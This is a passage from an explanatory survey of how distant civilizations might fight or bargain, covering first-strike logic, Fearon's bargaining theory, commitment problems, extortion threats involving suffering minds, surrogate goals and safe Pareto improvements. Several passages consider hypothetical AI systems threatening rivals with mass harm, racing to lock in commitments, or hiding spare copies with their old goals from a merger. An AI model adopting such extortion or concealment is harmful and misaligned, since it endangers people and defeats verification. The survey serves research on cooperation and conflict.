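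Gwern's main objection is that the victim might not know whom to punish. On Earth, satellites track missiles to their source, and the mix of isotopes in the fallout from a smuggled bomb shows who made it. An attacker in space could throw comets from the victim's own Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and the debris would show only that it came from the victim's own system. Civilization A could also steal a body from B's system and throw it at C, so that C would take revenge on B.

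The attacks that are hardest to trace are not the hardest to stop. Accelerating a comet like Halley's to half the speed of light takes hours of the Sun's entire output, and an attacker could not gather that much energy unnoticed in the victim's own system. A secret attacker could instead nudge comets onto collision courses at ordinary speeds, but they would take decades to fall towards the inner planets, and watchful defenders could push them aside. A projectile close to light speed is much harder to stop, but its course points back towards its origin unless it has turned on the way. A secret attack would work best against a young civilization that was not watching its own comets.

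Gwern's four features also explain only why a strike might succeed (s in the threshold example) and do not show that a neighbour is likely to attack. If peace is worth more than a successful strike, his conclusion also requires enough fear to set off the Hobbesian trap.

### What divides the two

Hidden forces are the least disputed point, since Gwern accepts that they are possible and Korhonen relies on them. Their effect depends on how much they lower the chance of a clean victory. With v = 0.9, waiting becomes risk-dominant once the attacker thinks there is more than a 44% chance that something will survive and destroy it. A civilization can benefit from hidden forces without revealing them, as long as potential attackers suspect they exist. However, if a fleet is set to retaliate when signals from home stop, a broken transmitter could send it to war.

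The deterrent value of those hidden forces depends on whether survivors can identify the attacker. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of leaving survivors who can retaliate, but they have only a 10% chance of working out who attacked them. The risk of punishment is then 5%, the same as for a strike that succeeds 95% of the time against a victim who always knows the attacker. If the attacker is as content with an unpunished failure as with a success, the threshold falls from 55% to 14.5%. Korhonen thinks attackers have to fear identification, since survivors might eventually deduce where the attack came from, while Gwern considers identification nearly hopeless. The victim would have one suspect if there were only two civilizations in the region and many if there were hundreds, though an innocent neighbour might then have to fear revenge for attacks it did not make.

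Rapid technical change makes waiting more dangerous, because a neighbour may grow stronger, but it also makes striking more dangerous, because the neighbour may have grown stronger before the weapons arrive. Distance determines which effect matters more. If an attacker 10 light-years away uses projectiles that travel at 90% of light speed, its information about the target is 21 years old on impact. At 200 light-years the information is 422 years old, about the time between the first telescopes and today. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for close neighbours, and Korhonen's for distant ones.

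The number of inhabited systems matters because possible witnesses change the incentives to strike first. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist undetected. Something may then be preventing these civilizations from attacking one another, since otherwise the nearby one would probably not have survived. If both sides reasoned this way, each would think an attack unlikely, and fear would not drive either to strike first. Jebari and Asker do not identify what prevents the attacks. If civilizations survive only because they hide well, finding one would be no reason to think an attack unlikely.

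Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, compares 16 treatments of the decision to strike and finds that ten assume everyone who could act is already known. He argues that no civilization could know this, and asks how far a case for striking still holds when unseen parties might attack the striker, destroy the neighbour themselves or help a civilization that holds back.

In his main example, a civilization has found a neighbour that it knows will keep attacking. The civilization has a 90% chance of surviving any period in which nobody attacks it. Each attack by the neighbour has a 99% chance of destroying it, and each of its own strikes has a 90% chance of succeeding. Over three periods, it is present at the start of 2.63 periods on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If an unseen party might also act, striking is guaranteed to be the better choice only when the chance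 of that party acting is at most 44.5%. Over 201 periods, the limit falls to 3.9%.

This is a worst-case result. Above the limit, some belief about the unseen parties makes another choice better, but many other beliefs would still favour striking. The limit's steep fall over time depends on the possibility that unseen parties will help. If none would, the limit for the longest case is 47.4%. The limit is below one half for restraint as well as for striking, so Dam's result does not support peace in general. It does weaken Gwern's claim that pre-emption is nearly certain, because he does not consider unseen witnesses who might intervene.

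Dam also shows that witnesses could make a strike safer, contrary to what Korhonen expects. Suppose a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once and probably fails. A strong enemy with only one weapon might then doubt that the striker will still be there, and use the weapon on someone else. In one worked case, the striker is present at the start of 4.87 of seven periods on average, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. The example requires a particular combination of enemies, so it does not show that witnesses usually help an aggressor. A civilization that had found only one neighbour could not tell which combination it faced.

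## Bargaining theory: dividing resources without war

Two civilizations that fear each other still have a reason to look for a deal before attacking. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some division agreed in advance should leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) calls this the central puzzle about war and asks what stops rational parties from finding that division. He writes about human states, but his argument applies to any two parties that can compare outcomes.

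### The bargaining range

Suppose civilizations A and B dispute a group of stars. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A a share a of the stars' value and costs B a share b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If they agree instead that A gets a share x and B gets the rest, both prefer the agreement whenever

p − a < x < p + b.

The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to war. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 20% of the resources' value, fighting is worth 40% to A and 20% to B, so both sides are better off with any split that gives A between 40% and 80%. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs.

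Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so two sides with little to gain from each other have a wide bargaining range even if war would do only modest damage. If conquering a galaxy uses more resources than it yields, as Wiblin expects, A would rather get nothing than fight.

The result also depends on each side's attitude to risk. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) notes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Suppose each side's value rises with the square root of its share, so that four times the territory is only twice as good. Even if war wasted no resources, A would then accept any share above 36% rather than fight, and B any share above 16%.

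A civilization with the opposite attitude might want one culture everywhere and value half a galaxy at much less than half of a whole one. If each side's value rises with the square of its share, A will accept no less than 63% and B no less than 45%, even with war costs of 20% each, so no split satisfies both. Fearon compares leaders with such preferences to compulsive gamblers and doubts that many have existed.

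### Attack and defence

A deal must also remove the incentive to attack first. Fearon replaces the single probability p with two, A's chance of winning if it attacks and its chance if B attacks. A must get enough that it would not gain by attacking, so the lower end of the range depends on A's chance as the attacker. The same condition applies to B, so the upper end depends on A's chance as the defender. The table keeps war costs at 20% for each side.

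| Who has the advantage | A's chance of winning if A attacks | A's chance of winning if B attacks | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, strongly | 85% | 35% | None |
| Attacker, slightly | 70% | 50% | 50% to 70% |
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 40% to 80% |
| Defender, slightly | 50% | 70% | 30% to 90% |
| Defender, strongly | 40% | 80% | 20% to 100% |

If Millidge is right that defenders have the advantage in wars between galaxies, nearly any division of resources at that scale would be stable. There may be no stable division between neighbouring stars, where a single strike with a projectile travelling close to light speed might win a war.

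Fearon illustrates the second case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a truce to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the truce. Repeated meetings do not help, because a gunslinger who is killed cannot retaliate later. Hidden second-strike forces would restore the threat of retaliation.

He is less worried about the stag hunt, which he thinks two parties could settle by talking. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's argument that distant civilizations could not understand each other's promises matters most for this game, because it would rule out settling it that way.

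### Hidden strength

Each side needs a rough idea of who would win to find a split that both prefer to war. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 70% chance. With war costs of 20% for each side, A will not accept less than 60% and B will not accept less than 50%. These demands add up to 110%, so they fight, although a bargaining range exists under the true odds.

Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning a war. They can therefore disagree only if at least one has private information, for example about its weapons, plans or willingness to suffer losses. More intelligent parties could still disagree if one had a fleet that the other had never seen.

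War can follow even when only one fact is private. In a simple version of Fearon's model, A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. Suppose A knows that it has a 60% chance of winning and that war would cost it 20% of the disputed resources, but knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 40%, with every value equally likely. A demand for 60% would always succeed. But A gets the most on average, 62.5%, by demanding 70%, which carries a 25% risk of war.

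Fearon shows that talking first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war in this model. Every B would claim that it would lose little in a war, so A ignores the claim. A side can prove its resolve only by doing something that a less resolved side would not dare to do, such as mobilizing.

Signals of resolve, such as mobilizing forces, work badly between stars. If civilizations A and B are 10 light-years apart, B must wait at least 20 years to see how A responds to its mobilization, and A may mistake a show of resolve for an attack. B could reveal its hidden forces to get a better deal, but they would be much less useful for a second strike if A could locate them. If B's minds are unfamiliar, A might not even know what B would count as a loss.

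### Promises without an enforcer

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fail to make peace if one cannot credibly promise to keep a deal later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and his main example is preventive war.

Suppose B would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but A is growing, and in a few thousand years B's chance will be only 40%. War costs each side 20%, so fighting now is worth 50% to B. Once A has grown, it can offer B as little as 20%, because that is all B could then expect from fighting. A may promise to be generous, but nothing holds it to the promise. The most it can do is let B have everything in the meantime. If that period accounts for a share m of all the value the stars will ever yield, peace gives B

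m + 0.2(1 − m),

which exceeds 50% only if m is above 37.5%. A few thousand years would count for almost nothing to a civilization planning for billions, so B attacks. It need not fear an attack from A. It fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon sees a similar motive in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power.

Growth causes less trouble if it is gradual, because A can compensate B at each step. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common feature of such breakdowns. A could also give up some of what makes it stronger, as European states sometimes did when they let rivals gain territory to match their own. Millidge assumes that both sides have stopped inventing new weapons, which would remove one source of rapid shifts. The danger is greatest for young civilizations that are close to one another.

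A concession can shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A star system inside a neighbour's defences could pose the same problem. Two sides can avoid it if they can hand over territory in pieces too small to change either side's odds of winning a war by much.

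Each side also needs to check that the other is keeping the agreement. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a response to Bostrom, suggests that civilizations may be able to verify only what happens where their territories touch. That could be enough for a treaty about borders. Suppose two sides agree to keep armies at least 10 light-years from the frontier. An army moving at 2% of light speed, Hanson's guess for large forces, needs 500 years to cross that zone. Light from its departure takes 10 years, so the other side has 490 years to prepare. With a projectile at 99% of light speed, the other side would have only 37 days. Limits on weapons deep inside each territory would be much harder to check.

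Even a well-monitored treaty has to outlast the governments that signed it. If there is a 99% chance every 10,000 years that a civilization's descendants will continue to support a treaty, the chance that they support it throughout five million years, the time for one exchange of messages with Andromeda, is 0.7%. If the chance every 10,000 years is 99.9%, the result is 61%. A treaty is therefore safer if each new generation would have agreed to it anyway. Simple borders that neither side could gain by moving meet this condition better than complicated promises.

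### Goods that cannot be divided

Fearon's third cause is a prize that the parties cannot share, such as a throne. He finds it less convincing than the other two, because the loser can usually be compensated in another way, and the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate building contracts. A lottery with 60:40 odds would give A the same chance of winning as a war, without the destruction. Powell also argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. But the loser of the lottery would still have to hand over the prize, which is another commitment problem.

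Matter and energy are easy to divide, so disputes over things that can't be divided should matter less as a cause of war in space than on Earth. The exceptions would be unique places, such as a home planet, or moral demands that allow no compromise.

The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add a fourth cause, the cost of peace. Two armed neighbours must keep spending on weapons, while the winner of a war might not have to. If armed peace permanently costs each side a share g of the disputed resources, the bargaining range shrinks from both ends and disappears when 2g exceeds the combined costs of war. With war costs of 20% each, that happens when each side's defence takes more than a fifth of the resources. If civilizations spend most of what they have on border forces, as Hanson fears, that is therefore also a reason to expect war. Mutual disarmament would remove this cost, but only if each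 side could check what weapons the other had kept.

### Borders and trades

The simplest agreement divides territory where the two frontiers meet. It requires little communication, but a border set by arrival times may not match military strength. In the example of two civilizations a billion light-years apart, the one that started 200 million years earlier gets 55% of the space. Both sides prefer this split to war if the earlier civilization has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 20% of the space by fighting. If its chance of winning were 90%, it would insist on at least 70%. Defence dominance widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war, which makes the range more likely to include the border set by arrival times.

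Civilizations that value resources differently can do better than splitting each resource equally. Suppose civilizations A and B are dividing bright stars and cold gas. All the stars would give A 0.8 of its possible value, and all the gas would give it 0.2. For B, these values are reversed. If each takes half of both resources, each gets 0.5. If A takes all the stars and B all the gas, each gets 0.8.

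This gain depends entirely on the difference between them. If both got half their value from each resource, the trade would give each 0.5, the same as the equal split. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives an extreme case in which a queen wants only paperclips and a king wants only staples. Both are made from steel, so one can gain steel only if the other loses the same amount. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, since most resources suit some goals better than others, and some goals are compatible, as when a society is both happy and virtuous.

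Parties with nothing to trade still gain from avoiding war. Hostility further narrows the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war, because it raises the stakes without raising the damage. Suppose each side hates every star the other holds as much as it values every star of its own. The stakes double, so damage that equaled 20% of the stakes for each side now equals 10%, and the range narrows from 40%–80% to 50%–70%. If each side hated the other's stars three times as much as it valued its own, the range would be 55%–65%. The range never disappears completely, but small errors in judging strength would then be enough to start a war.

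### Merging goals

Artificial minds might be able to go further than a treaty by merging into one. *Values handshakes*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander in which an AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one from Andromeda wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could replace themselves with a single AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI would use each resource for the product it suits best, without any trading, and a third party could not set the two against each other.

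The wording of the joint goal can greatly change how the resources are divided. Suppose the new AI counts each paperclip as 0.6 points and each thumbtack as 0.4, and a tonne of steel makes equal numbers of either. It would then make only paperclips, and the Andromedan AI would get nothing. If it instead maximizes the product P^0.6 × T^0.4, where P and T are the amounts of steel it uses for paperclips and thumbtacks, it divides the steel 60–40. In the example of stars and gas above, either formula gives each side 0.8.

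Each AI would have to verify the other's real strength, because otherwise they could not agree on the weights. This is the problem of private information again. Each would also have to verify that the new AI has the agreed goal. They could build it together and inspect every part, but this would work only if they understood how a mind's goals arise from its design. Some AIs may have no separate set of goals to read out and combine. Finally, each would have to verify that the other had not kept a hidden fleet or a spare copy of itself with the old goals.

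That last condition is the hardest to check. Jointly inspecting the new AI would not reveal a fleet hidden in another galaxy. Light lag also prevents either side from switching over all at once. If one side rules a region 100 million light-years across, those on the far side might not learn of the merger for 100 million years, and might then refuse to join.

### Cooperation without contact

Some civilizations are too far apart for even light to pass between them, so they will never be able to sign a treaty. Oesterheld argues that they could still cooperate, and starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players each decide separately whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. A player always earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all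 defect.

If the other 19 players were exact copies of you, they would choose as you do, so you could expect $38 from cooperating and $5 from defecting. Oesterheld extends this argument to people who reason in similar ways. Your choice is evidence about what they will choose, even though it does not cause their choices.

He then applies the idea to a universe that may contain a vast or infinite number of civilizations. Suppose many of them care to some extent about what happens far away, and a billion of them reason somewhat as we do. If our decision to help other civilizations' values makes each of those billion one percentage point more likely to do the same, we can expect 10 million more to help. No civilization has to check what the others did, and the ones that benefit from our help need not be the ones that help us. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*,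 Oesterheld compares this to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself, where you don't need to see what the copy did.

The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. According to causal decision theory, you should consider only what your action causes, so you should defect even against copies of yourself. Evidential decision theory also counts what your action tells you about the world, so it recommends cooperating with copies, as do several newer theories. Philosophers often test these views on Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with a smaller prize. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers would take both, as causal theory recommends, and 20% only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory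 were especially likely to take both. He finds the case against causal theory much stronger than the case for it, but if he is wrong, there is no reason to cooperate with civilizations that we cannot affect.

He also lists practical conditions. The distant civilizations must care about places they will never see, others must be able to work out roughly what they want, and the gains from helping them must outweigh the losses. For example, outsiders can do nothing for someone who cares only about their own species.

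Oesterheld's theory is of little use to neighbours who can see each other. In a variation on the game, a postal worker tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You can then learn almost nothing new about their choices from your own, so the reason to cooperate disappears. Light from a neighbouring civilization would have the same effect if it showed how that civilization treats others. Oesterheld replies that a player could commit to cooperating before hearing the news, but a civilization would have to be very confident in his theory to do that with a hostile neighbour. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his original paper, no longer treats the subject as a priority, though its *Overview* of this work lists papers up to 2025.

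In a 2024 paper that is still a draft, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate the cosmos. They might be galactic civilizations, AIs, gods, or the creators of a simulation that we live in. Members of the host might develop shared norms through contact or, even at a distance, by predicting each other's choices and acting accordingly. Bostrom concludes that humanity should design any superintelligent AI to respect such norms.

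This could partly make up for the lack of an enforcer. Bostrom allows that members of the host may be in open conflict, but suggests that even two members at war might both want a strong arbitrator to end the fighting, and that a well-behaved newcomer could help make peace.

Replies to Bostrom's paper differ widely. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) welcomes it as a sign that secular thinkers are coming closer to belief in God. *What can we say about the cosmic host* is more sceptical, and presents Bostrom's reasoning as a series of steps, each depending on the earlier ones. The argument first requires advanced civilizations to be rational, able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Those preferences must then give us reasons to act, and a superintelligent AI must be able to discover them. The post doubts that very different minds could model each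 other well enough for their choices to match.

Norms last because several parties expect each other to follow them, which distinguishes them from rules that a stronger party can impose with almost no loss to itself. If one civilization is far older and more powerful than its neighbours, an apparent cosmic norm may only be a rule it imposes on them.

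## Bargaining theory: threats, extortion and suffering

In the bargaining models discussed so far, each side threatens only to fight for resources it wants. A civilization could also threaten to do something it doesn't want to do, and demand concessions for not doing it. This is extortion, and some researchers think it could be one of the main causes of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The most effective threat targets whatever the victim cares about most. A paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips, so a threatener can do nothing worse to it than reduce their number. If a civilization cares only about its own members, a threatener has to endanger them. But if it cares about every mind that can suffer, a threatener can threaten to harm any such mind, including minds it creates for the purpose.

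In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann calls threats an important source of s-risks in which someone chooses to cause harm. He imagines an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned human preferences. A rival AI might threaten to do whatever most effectively violates those preferences, such as killing people. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the same organization covers cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems more broadly.

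In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. She could also threaten to withhold something good, but they think threatening harm usually gives her more leverage for the same amount of resources. On a moral view that gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats would make the whole future worse than nothing.

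A threatener could create suffering using a small share of its energy if simulated minds can feel pain, which philosophers dispute. If a simulated mind used about 20 watts, as a human brain does, a Type II civilization could run 2 × 10²³ such minds on 1% of its star's output. That is about 25 trillion times the number of people alive today.

Settling space could also cause suffering on this scale without any threats. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, lists several ways this could happen. Settlers might spread wild animals to new planets, run simulations of evolution, or build programs that feel something like pain as they work. Military planners might simulate battles in such detail that the simulated soldiers suffer. In all these cases the suffering is a side effect, and people who object to it could ask for a design that causes less, whereas an extortioner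 chooses the harm because the victim finds it terrible.

### Extortion, deterrence and ordinary bargaining

Suppose civilization A makes a threat against its neighbour B.

- In ordinary bargaining, A threatens to fight for a disputed star unless B agrees to share it. A would gain something from fighting.
- In deterrence, A threatens to destroy B's fleet if it enters A's territory. B can avoid the harm by leaving A alone.
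- In extortion, A threatens to create a trillion suffering minds unless B gives up a star that A has no claim to. A gains nothing from the suffering, and B ends up worse off than if it had never met A, whether or not it pays.

These distinctions depend on who owns what. If both civilizations claim the star, each may regard its own threats as deterrence and the other's as extortion. Baumann expects it to be difficult to build an AI that reliably distinguishes threats from mutually beneficial trade. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that legal systems ban blackmail but still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that an objective line is hard to draw. A civilization that refused to respond to any threat might also reject ordinary bargains and so end up in avoidable wars.

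### When a threat pays

Suppose two civilizations have equal resources. One demands 10% of the other's, and carrying out its threat would cost it 1% of its own. If the victim yields with probability q, the threatener's expected gain, in percentage points, is

10q − 1 × (1 − q) = 11q − 1.

This is positive if q is above 1/11, so the threatener gains on average if the victim yields more than one time in eleven. The threshold falls quickly as the harm takes fewer resources to inflict.

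| Cost of carrying out the threat (share of the threatener's resources) | A demand for 10% pays if the victim yields more often than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 time in 2 |
| 1% | 1 time in 11 |
| 0.1% | 1 time in 101 |
| 0.01% | 1 time in 1,001 |

If everyone knows that the victim never yields, a threatener has no reason to make a threat, because it can expect only the cost of carrying it out. A victim that sometimes yields can still deter threats. When the threat costs 1% to carry out, yielding one time in twelve is rare enough.

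Refusing is harder once someone has made a threat. Suppose the threatened harm is as bad for the victim as losing 30% of its resources, while giving in would lose it 10%. If the victim considers only this one case, it should refuse only if it thinks the threatener is less than one-third likely to act. Carrying out the threat after a refusal would also be a loss for the threatener, which would spend 1% of its resources and gain nothing. Each side therefore does best if it visibly commits to its position before the other does.

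A civilization can adopt a policy of refusing to give in to threats long before contact and without anyone's cooperation, which is a major advantage when civilizations meet at a distance. But the policy deters only threateners that know about it and believe it. Baumann also warns that, to discourage others from adopting such policies, threateners may punish civilizations that do, and that the punishment would harm what the victim really cares about.

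### How threats come to be carried out

Mistakes about the other side are one cause. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener that alone knows how much it would cost to carry out a threat, including damage to its reputation and reactions from third parties. Suppose the victim in the example believes that the cost is 1%, and decides that yielding one time in 20 is rare enough to deter threats. If the real cost is 0.1%, the threatener can expect to gain

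0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.405% of the victim's resources

from each threat. It therefore makes the threat, and 19 times out of 20 the victim refuses and the threatener inflicts the harm.

Another cause of conflict is a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit before the other does. In an example from a research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has. Similarly, a threatener might commit to punishing any refusal while its victim commits to refusing.

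News of a commitment can't travel between stars faster than light. If two civilizations 10 light-years apart make commitments less than 10 years apart, neither can know about the other's when making its own. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the gap would have to be at least 2.5 million years for the second civilization to know about the first one's commitment. Wiblin expects settling a galaxy to take only a few million years, so if both civilizations set their policies during that phase, they would probably do so without knowing each other's. However, distance also weakens the reason to hurry, because committing first helps only if the other side finds out before it decides.

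A threatener might also carry out a threat to build a reputation. In the example, it loses 1% by doing so, which is worthwhile if this raises the next victim's chance of handing over 10% by more than ten percentage points. This works only if other potential victims will see what happened. News would take only years to travel between neighbouring stars, but expanding civilizations in Hanson and colleagues' model are typically hundreds of millions of light-years apart.

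### Surrogate goals

Baumann's essay proposes a way to make threats harmless without making the victim less likely to give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016, and the name "surrogate goals" to Baumann.

In the essay, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice then changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice gives in, she loses the same amount of money as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives.

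A civilization might similarly decide to care about whether its neighbours waste energy. Suppose it yields to one threat in five. A threatener that would have spent 1% of its resources on creating suffering can threaten to burn that 1% instead, and its expected gain is still 1.2%. In the other four cases, the threatener burns the energy and nobody suffers.

The threat to burn energy has to be as attractive to the threatener as the threat to cause suffering. If the threatener lost 2% by burning energy, that threat would be worthwhile only if the victim yielded more than one time in six, so the threatener would prefer to threaten suffering. If it lost 0.5%, the threshold would be one in 21, and more civilizations would try extortion. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a key obstacle, because one side or the other will usually be unsure how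 the two threats compare. For example, other civilizations might punish a neighbour that tortured minds but not one that wasted energy.

The victim must also respond equally to the harmful threat and the harmless one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, trained and prompted language models to do this. They point out that if the victim cares equally about both, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The victim could yield slightly less often to the harmful one, but a threatener that did not understand the surrogate goal would then be refused more often and do more harm.

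Baumann gives several further conditions:

- The new goal must not interfere with the victim's other plans. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur by chance. The goal could also apply only to spheres that someone makes as a threat, but then the victim must be able to recognize threats.
- The threatener must believe that the goal is real. Once Alice has it, she has a reason to keep it secret, since anyone who knows about it can use it against her, so it is easier for her to announce the change in advance.
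- The victim must keep the goal. Otherwise it might later drop the goal or protect it with yet another surrogate.
- Victims who share a concern may have to coordinate. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but choose different surrogate goals, Bob can still put pressure on the whole family at once by threatening her life.

The need to coordinate is a serious problem for civilizations. A threat of mass suffering puts pressure on every compassionate civilization that hears of it, but a threat to waste energy affects only those that have adopted the goal of preventing such waste. A threatener with several compassionate neighbours might therefore still prefer to threaten suffering.

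Over interstellar distances, the main problem with a surrogate goal is making it credible. Baumann suggests that an advanced AI might check another's goals by running a faithful simulation of it, which would require detailed knowledge of its design. Branches of one civilization might have that knowledge of each other, but strangers who have only exchanged signals would not. Baumann argues that if the threatener does not believe in the surrogate goal, the victim is no worse off than without it, so a civilization might adopt one as a precaution.

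### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) call a change to the rules of a game safe if it leaves every party at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do.

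1. Each commission can demand the desert and send an army, or give up the desert and keep an army for defence. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war.
2. They could also leave out the army and send only a leader to make the demand. But an armed neighbour could then invade, so neither commission would choose this.
3. The two governments tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war.
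4. The commissions now face the same choice as before, with the same rewards. They should therefore make the same decisions, but where they would have gone to war, two leaders now both claim the desert and nobody dies.

Each government's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise either could invade its unarmed neighbour. The governments need only assume that the commissions never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way. The governments don't need to predict what the commissions will do or agree on a fair division.

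The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes a version in which the two sides bargain as before but, if they fail to agree, simulate a war and accept its result. As with a lottery, the loser would still have to hand over the prize. If the simulation is too detailed, it could also cause the suffering that Tomasik fears from military planning.

Each side must also want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. Each employer gets a payoff of 3 from their preferred slot and 1 from either of the other two. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. The programs can check for this outcome in advance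 and switch to the third slot, which gives each employer 1.

Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, players always prefer programs that guarantee them at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. In the extortion example, the efficient outcomes are that the victim pays or that the threatener backs down. The victim would therefore lose at most 10%, instead of the equivalent of 30%, and the threatener would lose nothing. They could achieve this if the victim destroyed a tenth of its resources instead of handing them over.

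But a threatener that expected this fallback would risk nothing by making a threat, and would gain whenever the victim paid. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognizes this kind of problem in its agenda, arguing that parties will agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if this does not encourage the other side to demand more. The result also requires that each side can read the other's program exactly and trusts the other not to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that both submit their programs at the same time, which is a reasonable approximation for civilizations too far apart to see each other's choices. Reading the programs is a much bigger obstacle, because a civilization could send its code by radio, but the receiver could not tell whether that code was really in control.

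Promises that the other side can check by watching are more practical. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on such promises, including disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. Neighbours could see a forbidden fleet leave, but a promise not to create suffering minds would be much harder to check, because outsiders can't see what kind of minds a computer is running.

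### Disclosing information on conditions

The previous section described a case in which A demands 70% of the disputed resources because it does not know how much war would cost B, and accepts a 25% risk of war. B could tell A the truth, but if war would cost B a lot, A would demand even more. In a 2023 paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed that each side could commit to reveal private information only if the other has first committed to use it in an agreed way.

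Suppose A commits to demanding 60% plus a quarter of B's cost of fighting. B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40%, so A gets 65% on average, compared with 62.5% when it has to guess B's cost. They never fight, and B always gets at least the 30% that a demand for 70% would leave it. This works only if A can verify the cost that B reveals, because B would otherwise understate it.

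*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. B could keep its forces hidden by disclosing only facts that do not help an attacker, such as how much it values the disputed stars, but such facts are among the hardest to verify.

### What distance does to extortion

Most of this work is about AI systems on one planet or groups within one society. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they mostly imagine bargaining before widespread space settlement. They also say they have not looked closely at threats, and that there is very little public writing on the topic, partly because learning about it can make threats more likely. Several features of interstellar distance make extortion harder than their examples suggest.

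If Millidge is right that defenders have the advantage between galaxies, a threatener would struggle to harm anyone in its victim's territory. It could threaten to harm only minds that it already controls or creates, which would give it no leverage over a victim that cares only about its own people. But the defenders' advantage would also make it hard for a compassionate neighbour to invade and free minds that the threatener was tormenting.

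The threatener would also have difficulty collecting what it demanded. The victim could give up stars near the frontier, but the threatener's ships would have to travel there, and occupying a tenth of a territory hundreds of millions of light-years across could take many millions of years. The threatener could instead demand knowledge, which the victim could send at the speed of light, or a change in the victim's behaviour, which it might be unable to check.

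The victim would have little reason to trust the threatener to stop after one concession. A victim that gave up a tenth of its remaining resources ten times would have only 35% left. The victim would also have no way of knowing whether the suffering was real, or whether it had ended after the victim gave in. This makes bluffing attractive, which is good for the potential hostages, since a threatener that can bluff convincingly does not have to hurt anyone. But a victim that suspects a bluff might demand proof, which would give the threatener a reason to create the suffering where the victim could inspect it.

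These obstacles are smallest between neighbouring settlements descended from the same civilization. Payments could arrive within centuries, each side's weapons could reach the other's planets and habitats, and each side would know exactly which outcomes the other would find unbearable. They would also be the most likely to understand each other's minds well enough for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements to work.

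## Experiments and simulations: do strangers strike or cooperate?

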